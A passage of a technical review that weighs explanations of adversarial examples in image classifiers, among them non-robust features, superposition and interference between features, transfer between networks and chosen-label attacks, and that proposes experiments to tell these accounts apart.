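Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps them label ordinary pictures.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. The vulnerability of ordinary networks therefore depends partly on their training data.

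Two published replies limit what the relabelling result proves. Goh showed that perturbations can also add traces of robust features for the target class, and that these traces alone give a small amount of test accuracy in the random version. The traces can't explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the robust features point to the wrong answers. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't teach a new network to classify well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

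Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting these features means giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision. Their objection is about the goal, so it doesn't weaken the evidence. The relabelling experiment is still the best support for any of the accounts, because it tests a surprising prediction on real pictures.

### Features that share directions inside the network

More recent work looks for the mechanism inside the network. A layer with d numbers has room for only d perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the value the network reads for feature j is

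$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The total interference from other features stays small on ordinary images because few of them are active. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. If three of them are fully active, they add 0.15 to the target's reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a fifth of full strength adds 1.0, as much as if the target feature were fully present.

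*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested this in a small linear network. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the true label was the class with the largest total, so it could be recomputed exactly after every attack. When the middle layer had fewer numbers than there were classes, PGD found adversarial examples. When it had one number per class, PGD found none in 1,000 attempts. The class directions were then perpendicular, so an attack could use only the evidence for the two classes involved, and changing that evidence enough to change the model's label also changed the true label.

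They also report that PGD's perturbations closely matched the best ones predicted by their theory, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient, which PGD follows anyway.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of vision transformers and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted which other logits an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this evidence more indirect, because it correlates the effects of attacks with overlaps in the final layer and doesn't examine features recovered from inside the network. Stevinson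 and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the deepest layer they tested, a clean picture activated 126 features on average, one perturbed with FGSM activated 128, and one perturbed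 with PGD activated 351.

These results fit their account, but they also fit others. Adversarial training could make a network's activity easier to reconstruct simply by teaching it to ignore faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict. Gorton and Lewis also don't report how many features respond to random noise of the same size, so some of the 351 features may respond to any unusual input.

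### Explaining transfer

A perturbation transfers from one network to another only if both share the weakness it exploits. The geometric theorem implies that a misclassified input lies near each image, but not that two networks will misclassify the same inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that all networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear classifier. They computed adversarial examples on a deep MNIST network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network's mistakes, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports their suggestion. But 54.3% is well above the 11% expected if wrong digits were random, so something in the data, such as the resemblance between certain digits, probably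 also contributes.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of perturbations between networks to shared non-robust features. They trained five network designs on relabelled pictures whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Stevinson and colleagues found that the arrangement of features matters too. In their small networks, perturbations transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent and each network arranged its features differently. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and the transfer rate was 98%. The explanations are compatible because similar data can produce both similar features and similar arrangements.

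Neither explanation covers every perturbation. Perturbations made with I-FGSM's short steps transferred less well than those made with FGSM's single long step, probably because they exploited weaknesses specific to the substitute model.

### Explaining chosen labels

An explanation of attacks that force a chosen label has to show why every class is nearby, not just some wrong class. Under the linear account, each logit has its own gradient, so an attacker can raise any of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding one gradient step to random noise. The network then gave the chosen label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for "airplane" to 100% for "frog" and "truck". The large regions described by Salvatore and colleagues would lead to the same general result. Under Ilyas and colleagues' account, the attacker adds faint patterns that belong to the chosen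 class.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the geometric theorem to chosen labels. If the chosen class fills at least a share V of all possible images, the attacker needs to go at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

further than the theorem's distance for excluding the true label. For a class that fills a thousandth of the space, this is only 1.48. As noted earlier, though, real images don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In their experiments, forcing a chosen label on 90% of images took about 1.5 to 2 times the L2 distance needed to exclude the true one. For the AI-generated scenes, the ratio was no lower at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64.

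### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The clearest experiments change one possible cause and keep the others fixed. Ilyas and colleagues made a network more robust by changing the training images while keeping ordinary training. When Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of a layer without changing the task, adversarial examples appeared or disappeared. Data and network design can therefore each affect robustness, but the evidence for network design comes from a toy network.

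The relabelling experiment doesn't show whether perturbations depend more on predictive patterns in the data or on overlaps between features in the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations computed on a network with superposition activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network could also learn. A sharper test would compute the perturbations on a network with a very narrow layer, then train both narrow and wide networks on the relabelled pictures. If the perturbations carry predictive patterns from the data, both kinds of network should learn from them. If they mostly exploit overlaps peculiar to the narrow layer, the wide networks should learn much less.

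Tilting, by contrast, predicts that an attack confined to directions in which real images vary a lot should need much larger changes than an unrestricted one. Superposition still needs to be tested by reducing the overlap between features in a full-sized network, without changing its training data or accuracy, and then attacking it. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this yet.
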